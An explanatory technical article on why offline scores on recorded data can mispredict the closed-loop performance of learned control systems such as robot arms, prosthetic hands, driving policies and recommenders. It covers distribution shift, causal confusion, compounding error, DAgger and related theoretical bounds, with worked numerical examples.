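# Why offline evaluation scores can mispredict closed-loop performance in human-in-the-loop learned control systems

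## What is the difference between scoring a model on recordings and scoring it in use?

A learned control system is a device or service whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data rather than from hand-written rules. Robot arms, prosthetic hands, self-driving cars and recommender systems (software that picks the next film or product to show) can all work this way. Many also depend on people to supply examples, give commands or react to the results. Developers usually score a new model on recorded data first and in use later. A model with excellent results on recordings may do badly in use, where its own outputs help determine what happens next, and the model that scores best on recordings may not be the best one to release.

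### The control loop

In a control loop, sensors measure the state of something, a model chooses an action from the measurements, and the action changes the world that the sensors measure next. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of robot learning, uses the example of a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in its place. Suppose the gripper closes and misses the cup. The next camera image shows a closed, empty gripper, a scene created by the robot's own mistake, and the model has to choose the next action from there.

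Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, taught a small robot arm to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. A person steered the arm through the task 225 times while two cameras and the joint sensors recorded each attempt. Models then learned to predict what the person did next from the images and joint positions. In use, a model outputs a short run of movement commands, the arm carries them out, the cameras supply new images, and the model outputs the next run.

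A prosthetic hand's control loop passes through its wearer many times a minute. *Intuitive real-time control strategy for high-density myoelectric hand prosthesis* (Tam, Boukadoum and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that records the electrical activity of the forearm muscles with 32 electrodes. A neural network classifies that activity as one of six grips, and a majority vote over its recent outputs determines the command. Producing the command takes less than 116 milliseconds, and motors would then move the hand. If the grip is wrong, the wearer notices and tenses the muscles differently, so the next signal depends on the last output.

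A recommender's loop is usually slower and runs through people's choices. The platform shows a list, logs whether people click, buy or scroll past, and trains the next version of the model on that log. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) describes user behaviour and recommendations as evolving together.

People have different roles in these loops. A demonstrator shows how to do the task and then leaves, so nobody is steering Cowling's arm when it runs. An operator has a movement in mind and produces signals that a model, called a decoder, has to turn into that movement. The operator may be someone wearing a prosthetic hand or a paralysed person moving a cursor through a brain implant. The user of a recommender responds to whatever appears on the screen and has no intended movement to decode. These responses serve both as the measure of success and as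 new data.

The same person can first supply a system's training data and later operate it. For example, the wearer of a prosthetic hand records practice contractions as training examples before operating the hand.

The recordings for each job are missing something different. Demonstrations do not contain the robot's own mistakes. Practice contractions come from a person who gets no feedback about the network's output, which Tam and colleagues call "user blind". Logged clicks are responses only to the lists that an earlier recommender showed.

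### Offline and closed-loop evaluation

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The rule can be probabilistic, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) writes it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. A rollout is one run of a policy from start to finish with the loop closed, such as one attempt at the ball.

Cowling's models learned by behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the action a demonstrator took in each recorded situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this as ordinary supervised learning. The developer collects demonstrations, chooses a type of model and a loss (a number for how far the predicted actions are from the demonstrated ones), and adjusts the model to make the loss small. A large network can reach a small loss by memorising its examples, so developers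 keep a hold-out set, recorded data that they use only for scoring. Cowling held out 25 of the 225 demonstrations.

Offline evaluation means scoring a model on recorded data, where its outputs change nothing. For the arm, a program steps through the hold-out recordings, runs the model on each image and computes

error = average of |predicted command − demonstrated command|

over all the images, the six joints and the time steps that the model predicts. However wrong a prediction is, the next image still comes from the recording. It shows the arm where the demonstrator took it, and never where the model would have taken it.

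The same is true in other fields, though the scores differ. The usual offline score for a muscle decoder is accuracy, the share of recorded signal snippets that it matches to the gesture the person was asked to make. Recommender researchers hide part of each person's history and check how well the model predicts or ranks the hidden items.

Closed-loop evaluation scores a model while its outputs affect what it observes next, either in a simulator or live. Cowling set out the balls in ten standard layouts, gave the arm 30 seconds for each and noted whether the ball reached the basket. In *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (Hariri, Englehart and Scheme, 2026), sixteen people steered a cursor with their forearm muscles. An attempt counted as a hit if the cursor reached a target and stayed inside it for 0.75 seconds before an eight-second limit ran out. Online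 platforms run A/B tests, live experiments that randomly assign users to two versions of a system and compare what they do.

Papers on driving and brain-computer interfaces often call offline evaluation "open-loop evaluation." Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, use the term for comparing a planned path with a human driver's logged path. In control engineering, however, an open-loop controller is one that chooses its commands without measuring the outcome as it goes, as *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) explains. A driving policy that continually takes in new camera images is therefore a closed-loop controller even when its evaluation is open-loop, and the word "offline" avoids this confusion.

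Only closed-loop evaluation can expose a policy to situations caused by its own actions. The recordings may not include some of these situations (distribution shift), and one mistake may lead to situations where further mistakes are more likely (compounding error).

### Why developers score on recordings at all

Researchers score models on recordings mainly because live trials take so much time and labor. Each attempt by Cowling's arm took minutes of someone's attention and a reset by hand. Cowling scored 700 intermediate versions of the models offline. Testing each one live ten times would have taken 7,000 rollouts, while the whole bench analysis used 930. Human participants are even scarcer. Hariri and colleagues fitted nine controllers into sessions of about an hour, which left no time to test combinations of their training methods as well.

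Scoring a recommender in use takes weeks and many users. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) notes that live experiments may need millions of people to detect a small effect, and that those people may get worse service in the meantime. In driving or health care, an untried policy could physically harm people, a risk that scoring on recordings avoids.

Shared recordings also let laboratories compare their models under identical conditions, which no two live platforms offer. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which more than 70% of published recommender studies relied on offline evaluation.

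Offline scores are also precise. Cowling's hold-out set contains 13,372 images, enough to estimate a model's average error to within a few percent, while a success rate from ten rollouts is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. But the offline score measures how closely the model copies the recordings, which may be a poor predictor of how often the ball lands in the basket.

Recommender systems are often evaluated in two stages. Developers first narrow down the candidates with offline scores, which are easier to get than live results, and then run a live test on the few that remain. This works only if the offline stage doesn't eliminate the good candidates.

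### Level, ranking and selection

An offline score can support claims of different strength about live performance. The strongest is about level, or how well a model will do, for instance that users will reach 90% of their targets. A weaker claim is about ranking, or only which models will do better than others. The narrowest is about selection, that the model with the best offline score is the best one to use, or close to it.

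Predicting the level of live performance demands more of an offline score than ranking the models or selecting the best one. A score that predicted every model's live performance exactly would also get the ranking and selection right, but a score that overestimated every model by the same amount would still get both right. Often an offline score is also in different units from live performance. In the experiment by Hariri and colleagues, the controller with the highest offline accuracy, 90.6%, let people complete 67.2% of their targets. Accuracy was measured over snippets of signal and completion over movements, so there was little reason to expect the two figures to match.

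For many decisions, a model's offline score need not match its score in use. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper on choosing among treatment policies in health care, omits the usual measure of error in level on the grounds that offline scores used for selection only have to correlate well with true performance. The term "offline-online gap" covers differences in both level and ranking.

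The standard measure for ranking is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). It runs from −1, when two measures put the same items in exactly opposite orders, to +1, when the orders are identical. Take five invented models:

| Model | Offline accuracy | Offline rank | Live success | Live rank | Difference in rank | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 1 | 60% | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 91% | 2 | 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
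| C | 88% | 3 | 75% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 85% | 4 | 50% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 80% | 5 | 30% | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6. When there are no ties, the formula for n models is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

With n = 5 this gives 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. Five models are too few for this to be strong evidence of agreement. Of the 120 possible ways to order them, 14 score 0.7 or higher, so a random order would do at least this well about 12% of the time.

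Selection regret is the live performance lost by choosing the model with the best offline score instead of the model that performs best live. Here A has the best offline score but succeeds 60% of the time, whereas B would have succeeded 80% of the time, so the regret is 20 percentage points. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru and colleagues, 2020) also uses a version called regret@k, for teams that can test the k models with the best offline scores live and keep the best one. With k = 2, the team would test both A and B and keep B, so the regret would be zero.

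Regret can be high despite a high rank correlation, or low despite a low one. Suppose another offline score had ranked the same five models B, E, D, A, C. The squared rank differences would add up to 20, making ρ zero, but the regret would also be zero because the best model came first. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) warns for this reason that rank correlation can mislead when the aim is to choose a policy. A team about to release one model should look at regret, while rank correlation and regret@k are more useful for drawing up a shortlist.

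Both measures use the live results as ground truth, but those results are noisy. If the success rates in the table came from ten rollouts per model, the 20-point regret could easily be due to chance. Paine and colleagues ran every policy for 100 episodes to get a reliable reference, which is easy in a simulator but laborious on real hardware.

Many offline scores measure error, where lower is better, and this reverses the sign of ρ. If we replace the accuracies in the table with error rates of 6%, 9%, 12%, 15% and 20% and rank both columns from largest to smallest, ρ becomes −0.7, even though the models are the same. A good correlation between an error measure and success is therefore negative. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) reports ρ = −0.61 between ordinary mean squared error and simulated success across 27 robot policies, so lower error tended to go with more success.

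Cowling found a rank correlation of +0.90 between hold-out error and success across five types of model, each trained on 200 demonstrations. The positive value means that types with higher error tended to succeed more. The two rankings were one swap of neighbours away from a complete inversion, and the type with the lowest error did worst on the bench. Part of this comes from the scoring, because errors grow the further ahead a model predicts, and Cowling scored some types over 24 time steps and others over as many as 100.

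## Why can a model that copies the recordings well still act badly?

A model can match the demonstrator closely in the recorded situations and then steer itself into others where it does badly.

### Two averages over different situations

Write π\*(s) for the action the demonstrator would take in situation s, and loss(π(s), π\*(s)) for how far the action of policy π is from it. Then

offline error = average of loss(π(s), π\*(s)) over situations s drawn from d_demo

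error in use = average of loss(π(s), π\*(s)) over situations s drawn from d_π

d_demo describes how often each situation comes up when the demonstrator is in control, and d_π how often it comes up when π is. The loss is the same in both lines, but in the second line π determines both the actions and the situations in which they are scored. A hold-out set is a sample from d_demo, so making it larger gives a more precise estimate of the offline error but adds no examples of the situations that only π reaches.

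A small steering problem shows how far apart the two averages can be. Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, negative to the left. At each step

x' = x + u + noise

where u is the steering correction and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The demonstrator steers u = −0.5x, which removes half of the deviation every time. The noise keeps pushing the vehicle off again, so its position settles into a spread with standard deviation √(0.01 / (1 − 0.5²)), or about 0.115.

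Policy C always outputs 0. Its error on the recordings is the size of the missing correction, 0.5|x|. The demonstrator keeps x small, so this error averages only 0.5 × 0.115 × √(2/π), or about 0.046. Policy D outputs −0.5x + 0.1, the demonstrator's rule plus a constant pull to the right. Its error is always 0.1, so C looks more than twice as good.

Each policy now drives for 100 steps from the centre of the lane. C never corrects, so the disturbances add up. After 100 steps, the variance of the vehicle's position is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so its root-mean-square distance from the centre is 1.0. D settles around x = 0.2, where its correction cancels its bias, and its position has the same spread as the demonstrator's. Its root-mean-square distance from the centre is √(0.2² + 0.115²), or about 0.23.

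| | Mean error on the recordings | Mean error in its own situations, over 100 steps | Distance from centre at step 100 (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Policy C | 0.046 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| Policy D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

C scores well offline because the demonstrator never let the vehicle get far enough from the centre for steering to matter much. About 95% of the recorded positions are within 0.23 metres of the centre, but after 100 steps C is outside that range in roughly four runs out of five. C would also score better than D on squared error. It would even do better in a very short live test, because for the first five steps it stays closer to the centre than D on average.

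When a robot works alongside someone, the recording also fixes that person's behaviour, as *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out.

### Shift from outside and shift from the policy's own actions

The drift of policy C is self-induced distribution shift, because C's own outputs led to the unfamiliar situations while the road stayed the same. Situations can also differ from the recordings because of outside shift, which is a change unrelated to the policy, such as dimmer light, prosthesis electrodes that sit slightly further round the forearm, or a new user who tenses the same muscles differently.

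An outside shift of this kind affected Cowling's arm. The demonstrations were recorded at about 500 lux, but the standard live tests took place in ordinary room light of 117 to 394 lux. One group of models left the rest position in 2 of 50 rollouts in the dim light and in 16 of 50 in brighter light. The hold-out set came from the same recording sessions as the training data, so it did not reveal the problem.

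A team can measure outside shift with new recordings, for instance by moving the electrodes and asking the wearer to repeat the practice contractions. The offline score then includes the effect of the move. Self-induced shift is harder to record in advance because it depends on the model's own mistakes, which differ from one model to the next. Developers can add some off-course examples to the training data, as driving teams have done with side-mounted cameras, but they have to guess which ones a future model will need.

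Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, tried to separate the two problems for driving policies. They first changed the camera images from one simulator's visual style to another's, keeping the vehicle's movements the same. The planned paths became much worse, but a learned correction to the network's internal image features recovered most of the loss. When they then let the policies drive, the gap between offline and closed-loop results widened once a simulation ran longer than the time covered by a single plan, and the correlation between the two scores fell sharply. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this second problem accounts for most of the gap. It is somewhat broader than self-induced shift because it also includes other drivers' reactions and the effect of carrying out only the start of each plan before making a new one.

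A change in the environment can also trigger shift caused by the policy's own actions. For example, a change in lighting may cause one bad movement, after which the policy has to continue from a position that no demonstrator was ever in.

### Causal confusion

C is an unusually simple policy. A large network trained on demonstrations may respond to everything in its input and still act badly, because it has learned to rely on a cue that accompanies the demonstrator's actions but doesn't cause them.

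*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this problem with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking very well by looking at the light. When the network drives, the light comes on only if the network has already braked, so it never starts to brake. An identical network that cannot see the dashboard has to rely on seeing a pedestrian ahead, so it drives better even though it has less information.

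They tested the idea on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and three Atari games. Each policy learned from demonstrations by an expert program. Each task had two versions, which used the same networks and demonstrations except that in one, the policy's input also included the expert's previous action. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen.

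All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. But those that received the previous action as input earned less reward when they acted, and either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or failed completely. In Pong, they had lower held-out loss than the policies without that input but also earned less reward, so choosing by offline score would have selected the worse policy.

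De Haan and colleagues added the misleading cue to these tasks on purpose, but they also cite an earlier driving experiment by other researchers in which nobody had added one. Two networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, identical except that one also received a record of where the car had just been. The network with the record predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of surprise, where lower is better) of 0.83 against 0.99. When it drove in the game, it covered little more than half the distance the other network did and had about twice as many collisions, 6.5 against 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely.

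De Haan and colleagues analyzed recordings from MountainCar in two ways, and neither separated the false cue from the real causes. They first measured how much information each input gave about the expert's action. The two real causes gave 0.38 and 0.71 bits, and the false cue, the previous action, gave 0.65. The standard next step is to measure what each input adds once the previous state and action are known. All three values then fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of the inputs was a cause. This second test fails because the car's previous state and action almost entirely determine its present state, so the present state adds almost no new information.

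Letting policies act did show which inputs mattered. The researchers trained a network that could ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets and compared the rewards. On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of runs were enough.

### Copying the previous action

People seldom change what they are doing from one thirtieth of a second to the next, so the previous action is usually a very good guess at the next one. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, imagine a driver waiting at a red light who sets off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action gets every frame right except the one where the driver switches from the brake to the accelerator, which is 99.5% accuracy on a 200-frame recording. When the policy itself controls the car, it repeats its own last action, which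 was to brake, so it never sets off when the light turns green.

This can happen even when the cue is not visible on the screen, because a policy that receives two or more successive images can often work out the last action from the difference between them. Several earlier groups had found that policies drove or moved worse when given past images, even though they fit held-out demonstrations better, which rules out ordinary overfitting (memorising the training examples).

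To look for copying, Wen and colleagues trained policies on six simulated robots. They hid the robots' speeds so that comparing the current observation with the previous one would help the policies. They also trained a separate small network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone. If a policy is copying, its actions should be easier to predict this way than the expert's, and this was the case on all six robots. For Hopper, one of the six, the prediction error was about eight times smaller on the policy's runs than on the expert's. The policies that were most predictable relative to the expert also tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward. One two-legged walker fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement when it should have bent.

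The researchers then changed the training to remove information about the previous action unless it also helped predict the next one. On Hopper, this raised the error on held-out demonstrations about tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.00948. Yet the reward more than doubled, from 293 to 683 (the expert scored 1,780), so choosing between the policies by offline error alone would have meant rejecting the better one.

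Past observations were still useful overall. On five of the six robots, even the copying policies earned more reward than policies that saw only one observation, because a single observation gave no information about speed. Removing the history would therefore have prevented the copying but made performance worse on most of the robots.

### Do current robot policies still take these shortcuts?

Most of the policies in these early experiments predicted one action at a time. Many current robots use diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a whole sequence of movements. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the predictability test on three simulated tasks and found that older-style policies still relied too heavily on past actions. Diffusion policies had the opposite fault,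 with a link between one action and the next that was about 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations. Training them to reproduce past actions along with future ones brought the link back towards the demonstrators' level and made the policies more successful. Copying past actions therefore does not seem to be the main problem with diffusion policies.

Other shortcuts remain. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password on buttons that changed places in every run. The robot had to remember how many buttons it had already pressed. To help, the researchers added a training objective that rewarded the network for working out this number from past images. The network became better at this on unseen demonstrations, but on the robot's own rollouts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and its task success fell from 56% to 19%.

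Their explanation is that expert demonstrations cover very few of the histories a robot can produce. For example, if demonstrators rarely miss a button, elapsed time is a good guide to how many buttons they have pressed, but not after the robot misses one. Predicting longer sequences of actions made the policies more robust but did not close the gap. When a real robot had to scoop marshmallows into a bowl, policies that used history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. Using history lowered success on two of the four real tasks and raised it on the other two.

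Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) are less pessimistic in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*. They trained close to 200 diffusion policies and found that much of the harm from long histories depended on the amount of data and the design of the network. On a task of fitting a square nut over a peg, long histories clearly lowered the success rate with 50 demonstrations, but the drop was no longer statistically significant with 200. They also got a real robot to do a version of the marshmallow task with 92 time steps of history and 100 demonstrations, though differences between the robots may explain why theirs did better.

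Agarwal and colleagues still found an offline-online gap in their data. With 50 demonstrations and a commonly used network design, longer histories lowered both the validation loss and the success rate. They did only one training run for each setting, and they suspect that overfitting followed by self-induced shift explains the result. They write that rigorous tests are still needed to determine whether causal confusion is responsible for such failures in diffusion policies.

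In more recent experiments, adding history has again lowered success. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) added past camera frames to π0.5, a large pretrained robot model, and success on tasks that need no memory fell from 65.7% to 43.7%. Compressing the past into a short summary raised it to 68.0%, so the raw frames caused the drop, not memory itself. In *RecallFlow* (2026), a long history also lowered a diffusion policy's success on standard tasks that need no memory, although the same kind of policy succeeded at least 99% of the time when it had to remember a single item.

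A model can learn a shortcut without using any history. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In the training demonstrations of one task, two burgers were always on the table at the start, and the operator packed one of them and then the fries, so a single remaining burger always meant that the fries came next. When a test began with only one burger, the models skipped it and went for the fries. *CofactVLA* (2026) describes a related failure in which such models ignore the instruction and follow a familiar layout. A model with either habit would still score well on a hold-out set with the usual layouts.

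### What an average error hides

Even if a policy in use met exactly the situations in the recordings, with no shift of either kind, its average error could still be a poor guide to success, because the average weights every frame equally.

Suppose a ten-second demonstration has 300 frames, and the gripper closes on an object during 15 of them. One model is 10 millimetres off during the grasp and 1 millimetre off in the other 285 frames, so its average error is 1.45 millimetres. A second model is 3 millimetres off in every frame. If the grasp tolerates errors of up to 5 millimetres, the first model drops the object every time and the second never does, even though the first has about half the average error.

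*Critical Interval MSE* addresses this by counting errors only during the short stretches that decide the outcome, such as when a gripper must line up with the mouth of a bottle. This score tracked success in rollouts more closely than the ordinary average did. It would also expose the copying driver at the traffic light, whose only mistake is on the one frame where the right action changes. It would not help with self-induced shift, because the frames still come from the demonstrator's run.

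How much an error matters also depends on the task. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' simulated tasks, the policies gripped a brick an average of more than a centimetre from the spot used in the demonstrations. They still succeeded because a brick is easy to hold off-centre. An error of that size at the mouth of a bottle could make the attempt fail.

Offline error can also penalise actions that would have worked. Suppose demonstrators steer around an obstacle to the left (−1) half the time and to the right (+1) the other half. A policy that always goes left has a squared error of 0 on half the recordings and 4 on the rest, for an average of 2. A policy that always outputs the midpoint, 0, drives into the obstacle but has a lower average error of 1.

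Robot tasks often allow several equally good actions. In one of Sobol Mark and colleagues' simulated tasks, demonstrators put two lemons in a bowl in whichever order they liked. A model that reaches first for the lemon the demonstrator took second makes a large error on that frame but does the job just as well. Cowling notes that policies that pick one of several plausible motions, such as diffusion policies, are sometimes marked wrong for this reason.

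Giving the model the information that the demonstrator had removes some of the ambiguity. At a junction, the same camera image can call for a left turn, a right turn or neither, so driving researchers gave the policy a navigation command as an extra input, as Guan and colleagues describe. There is no equivalent command for the lemons, because the demonstrators had no particular reason for their choice.

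## How do small errors grow over time?

In the lane example, both policies made errors at almost every step, but only C's errors added up. How fast errors add up depends on the kind of action, the training method and whether anything pulls the system back on course. Under different assumptions, researchers have proved results ranging from no growth to exponential growth.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the run's length

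*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total penalty for mistakes can grow quadratically with the length of a run. In a run of T steps, a policy repeatedly chooses from a short list of actions, such as steering left or right. Its error rate on the recordings, ε, is the share of the demonstrator's situations in which it picks a different action from the demonstrator. Each step carries a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible).

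1. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in one of the demonstrator's situations.
2. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the policy's error rate on the demonstrator's situations at that step.
3. After the mistake, the policy may be somewhere that the recordings do not cover, and ε puts no limit on its errors there. At worst it gets every remaining step wrong, which costs at most T.
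4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T × (ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_T). Since ε is the average of these T error rates, they add up to Tε, and the total is T × Tε.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the result as

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a run. One factor of T counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that it can spoil. In an ordinary prediction task, where one answer has no effect on the next question, the expected number of mistakes would be only Tε.

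Suppose ε is 0.01 and T is 100. The policy gets 99% of its decisions right on a hold-out set, but its chance of completing a run without any error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it never recovers from its first error, the chance that it is off course at step t is 1 − 0.99^t. Summed over 100 steps, this gives an average of about 37 wrong steps. (The match between the two figures is a coincidence.) If each error is repaired within five steps, only about 5 steps are wrong on average.

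| Steps in a run | Runs with no error | Average wrong steps, no recovery | Average wrong steps, each error lasting five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 82% | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 | 4.7 |
| 200 | 13% | 114 | 9.5 |

Without recovery, doubling a run from 10 to 20 steps makes the number of wrong steps almost four times as large. The growth slows in longer runs because a run of T steps cannot contain more than T wrong ones. The bound T²ε stops being informative at T = 100, where it equals 100 and allows every step to be wrong.

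The worst case described by the bound can occur. Ross and Bagnell constructed an imitation problem with quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite another example, by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. Its error rate is ε when it receives the correct previous item. When it uses its own previous output instead, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100 for ε = 0.01.

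*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) recommends thinking of T as an effective horizon, the length of time over which one mistake can affect what follows. A recommender that serves a million lists, or a robot arm that runs all day, need not have a large T if the effects of each mistake fade quickly.

### Labelling the policy's own situations

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), a method that collects the off-course examples missing from the demonstrations. It works in rounds:

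1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the situations that it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of these situations. These answers become training labels, but the system does not carry them out.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones, train again and return to step 2.

In the early rounds, the demonstrator can also take control for some steps, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations that later policies will never reach.

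Ross and colleagues proved a second bound for a policy whose error rate is ε in its own situations, not the demonstrator's. Imagine that the policy controls the first t steps of a run and the demonstrator controls the rest. If t is 0, the cost is the demonstrator's, and if t is T, it is the policy's. Raising t by one hands over a single decision, in a situation that the policy itself has reached. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Averaged over the run, each handover then adds at most uε, and the T handovers together give

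J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

The growth is linear if u stays small as runs get longer. This recoverability condition holds when the demonstrator could get back on course within a few steps of any mistake. If every mistake adds at most five wrong steps, u is 5, and the bound for ε = 0.01 and T = 100 is five extra wrong steps. But if a robot drops a glass, even the demonstrator cannot undo the damage. In such a task u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

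The ε in this formula has to be measured on labelled situations from the policy's own rollouts, not on an ordinary hold-out set, and the next policy will need new labels.

After enough rounds, roughly in proportion to T, DAgger is guaranteed to produce at least one policy with a low error rate in the situations it encounters. This error rate is close to the best that any policy of the chosen type could achieve on all the data collected so far. If that type of policy is too simple to fit the demonstrator's corrections, even the best may be poor. The proof also assumes a learning method with mathematical properties that deep networks generally lack, although Bagnell reports that DAgger often works well without them.

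Ross and colleagues trained a linear model to steer a kart from screen pixels in Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space so that the kart can fall off. When the model was trained only on recordings of a person driving, the kart fell off several times a lap, and more laps of training data did not help because the laps were all very similar. Bagnell notes that the model's error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, so overfitting was not the cause. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about one lap of new data in each, the kart never fell off.

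In Super Mario Bros., a policy trained only on an expert program's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further away, so its recordings did not include that situation. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but the expert labeled those situations with the correct actions, and later policies learned to get out.

DAgger is still a standard remedy for compounding errors, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), but it needs a demonstrator who is available after every round.

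### When longer runs carry no extra penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that ordinary behaviour cloning can sometimes avoid the horizon penalty without any new labels. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates the result, which applies to training with the log loss, −log π(a | s). This loss is small when the policy gives high probability to the demonstrator's action. Its sum over a run measures how probable the whole sequence of demonstrated actions is under the policy, so training fits entire runs even though the program computes the loss one step at a time.

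Suppose there are M candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's, and n recorded runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy satisfies

D² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ) / n

where D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much the policy's runs differ from the demonstrator's. If each run receives a score from 0 to 1, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the policy's average score is at most D below the demonstrator's. With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.05, D is about 0.058. The success rate is then at most about 6 percentage points lower, whether a run takes ten steps or ten thousand.

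T does not appear in this formula, but the quadratic bound still holds. That bound assumes a fixed error rate per step, whereas the log-loss result assumes a fixed number of recorded runs. Longer runs contain more labelled steps, which can lower the error rate. If training always produces a policy that matches the demonstrator from start to finish in 95% of runs, its error rate must be about 0.05% per step for runs of 100 steps and 0.005% for runs of 1,000. In both cases, T²ε is about 5% of the steps in a run.

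Held-out accuracy means little without the length of the task. At 99.9% accuracy per step, about 99% of ten-step runs are error-free, compared with only about 37% of 1,000-step runs.

The result assumes that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that when it is not, log-loss training can again produce a policy whose error grows with the length of the run, even though a better candidate exists. Changing the loss does not fully solve this problem, because any training method that sums a loss over individual steps has the same weakness. A different statistical method avoids the growth in principle but takes too much computation to be practical.

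In robotics, the policies a learner can choose from often don't include the demonstrator's. A person may act on something that happened ten seconds ago or is outside the camera's view, while the policy receives only the current image. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested policies that had to imitate an expert with more information than they had. Run length had a strong effect for behaviour cloning and a weaker one for DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found that run length had little effect on similar tasks when the policy could represent the expert, which suggests that the mismatch matters more than a shortage of data.

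### Why continuous actions can be worse

Classifying each action as right or wrong works poorly for continuous controls such as steering. A policy that chooses between left and right can be exactly right 99 times out of 100 and complete many runs without an error, but a policy that outputs a steering angle is almost always slightly wrong. If every mismatch counted as a mistake, ε would be close to 1 and the T²ε bound would rule out nothing. A more useful analysis considers the size of the errors and how the system amplifies or shrinks them over time.

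Suppose each step adds an error of 1 centimetre and multiplies the existing deviation by a factor ρ. After T steps, the deviation in centimetres is

1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(T−1)

| ρ | Deviation after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 cm |
| 0.9 | 10 cm |
| 1 | 1 m |
| 1.1 | 1.4 km |

In practice, a vehicle with ρ = 1.1 would crash long before the hundredth step.

The policy helps to determine ρ. Suppose a vehicle drifts back towards the centre of its lane without steering, following x' = 0.9x + u. If the policy steers u = kx, then ρ is 0.9 + k. A demonstrator with k = −0.4 halves the deviation at each step. With no steering (k = 0), the deviation still shrinks, but more slowly. A policy with k = 0.2 steers slightly the wrong way and makes the system unstable. If the demonstrator always stayed exactly at x = 0, the recordings would contain no information about k, and all three policies would have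 an offline error of zero.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that small errors can unavoidably grow when a policy imitates a demonstrator. They assume that disturbances die away exponentially fast, both when the system runs by itself and when the demonstrator controls it, and that the demonstrator's actions are a smooth function of the current state. The learned policy must also be smooth and use only the current state, and any randomness in its actions must have the same distribution in every state. Even so, in some tasks the policy's error in use exceeds the lowest error any learner could achieve in the situations the demonstrator encountered, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

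The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator, that the learner cannot tell apart using the recordings. Each demonstrator's way of steering keeps its own system stable but would make the other unstable. The learner could avoid instability by doing nothing, since both systems are stable without steering, but it would then fail to match the recordings. Any smooth policy that matches them makes at least one system unstable.

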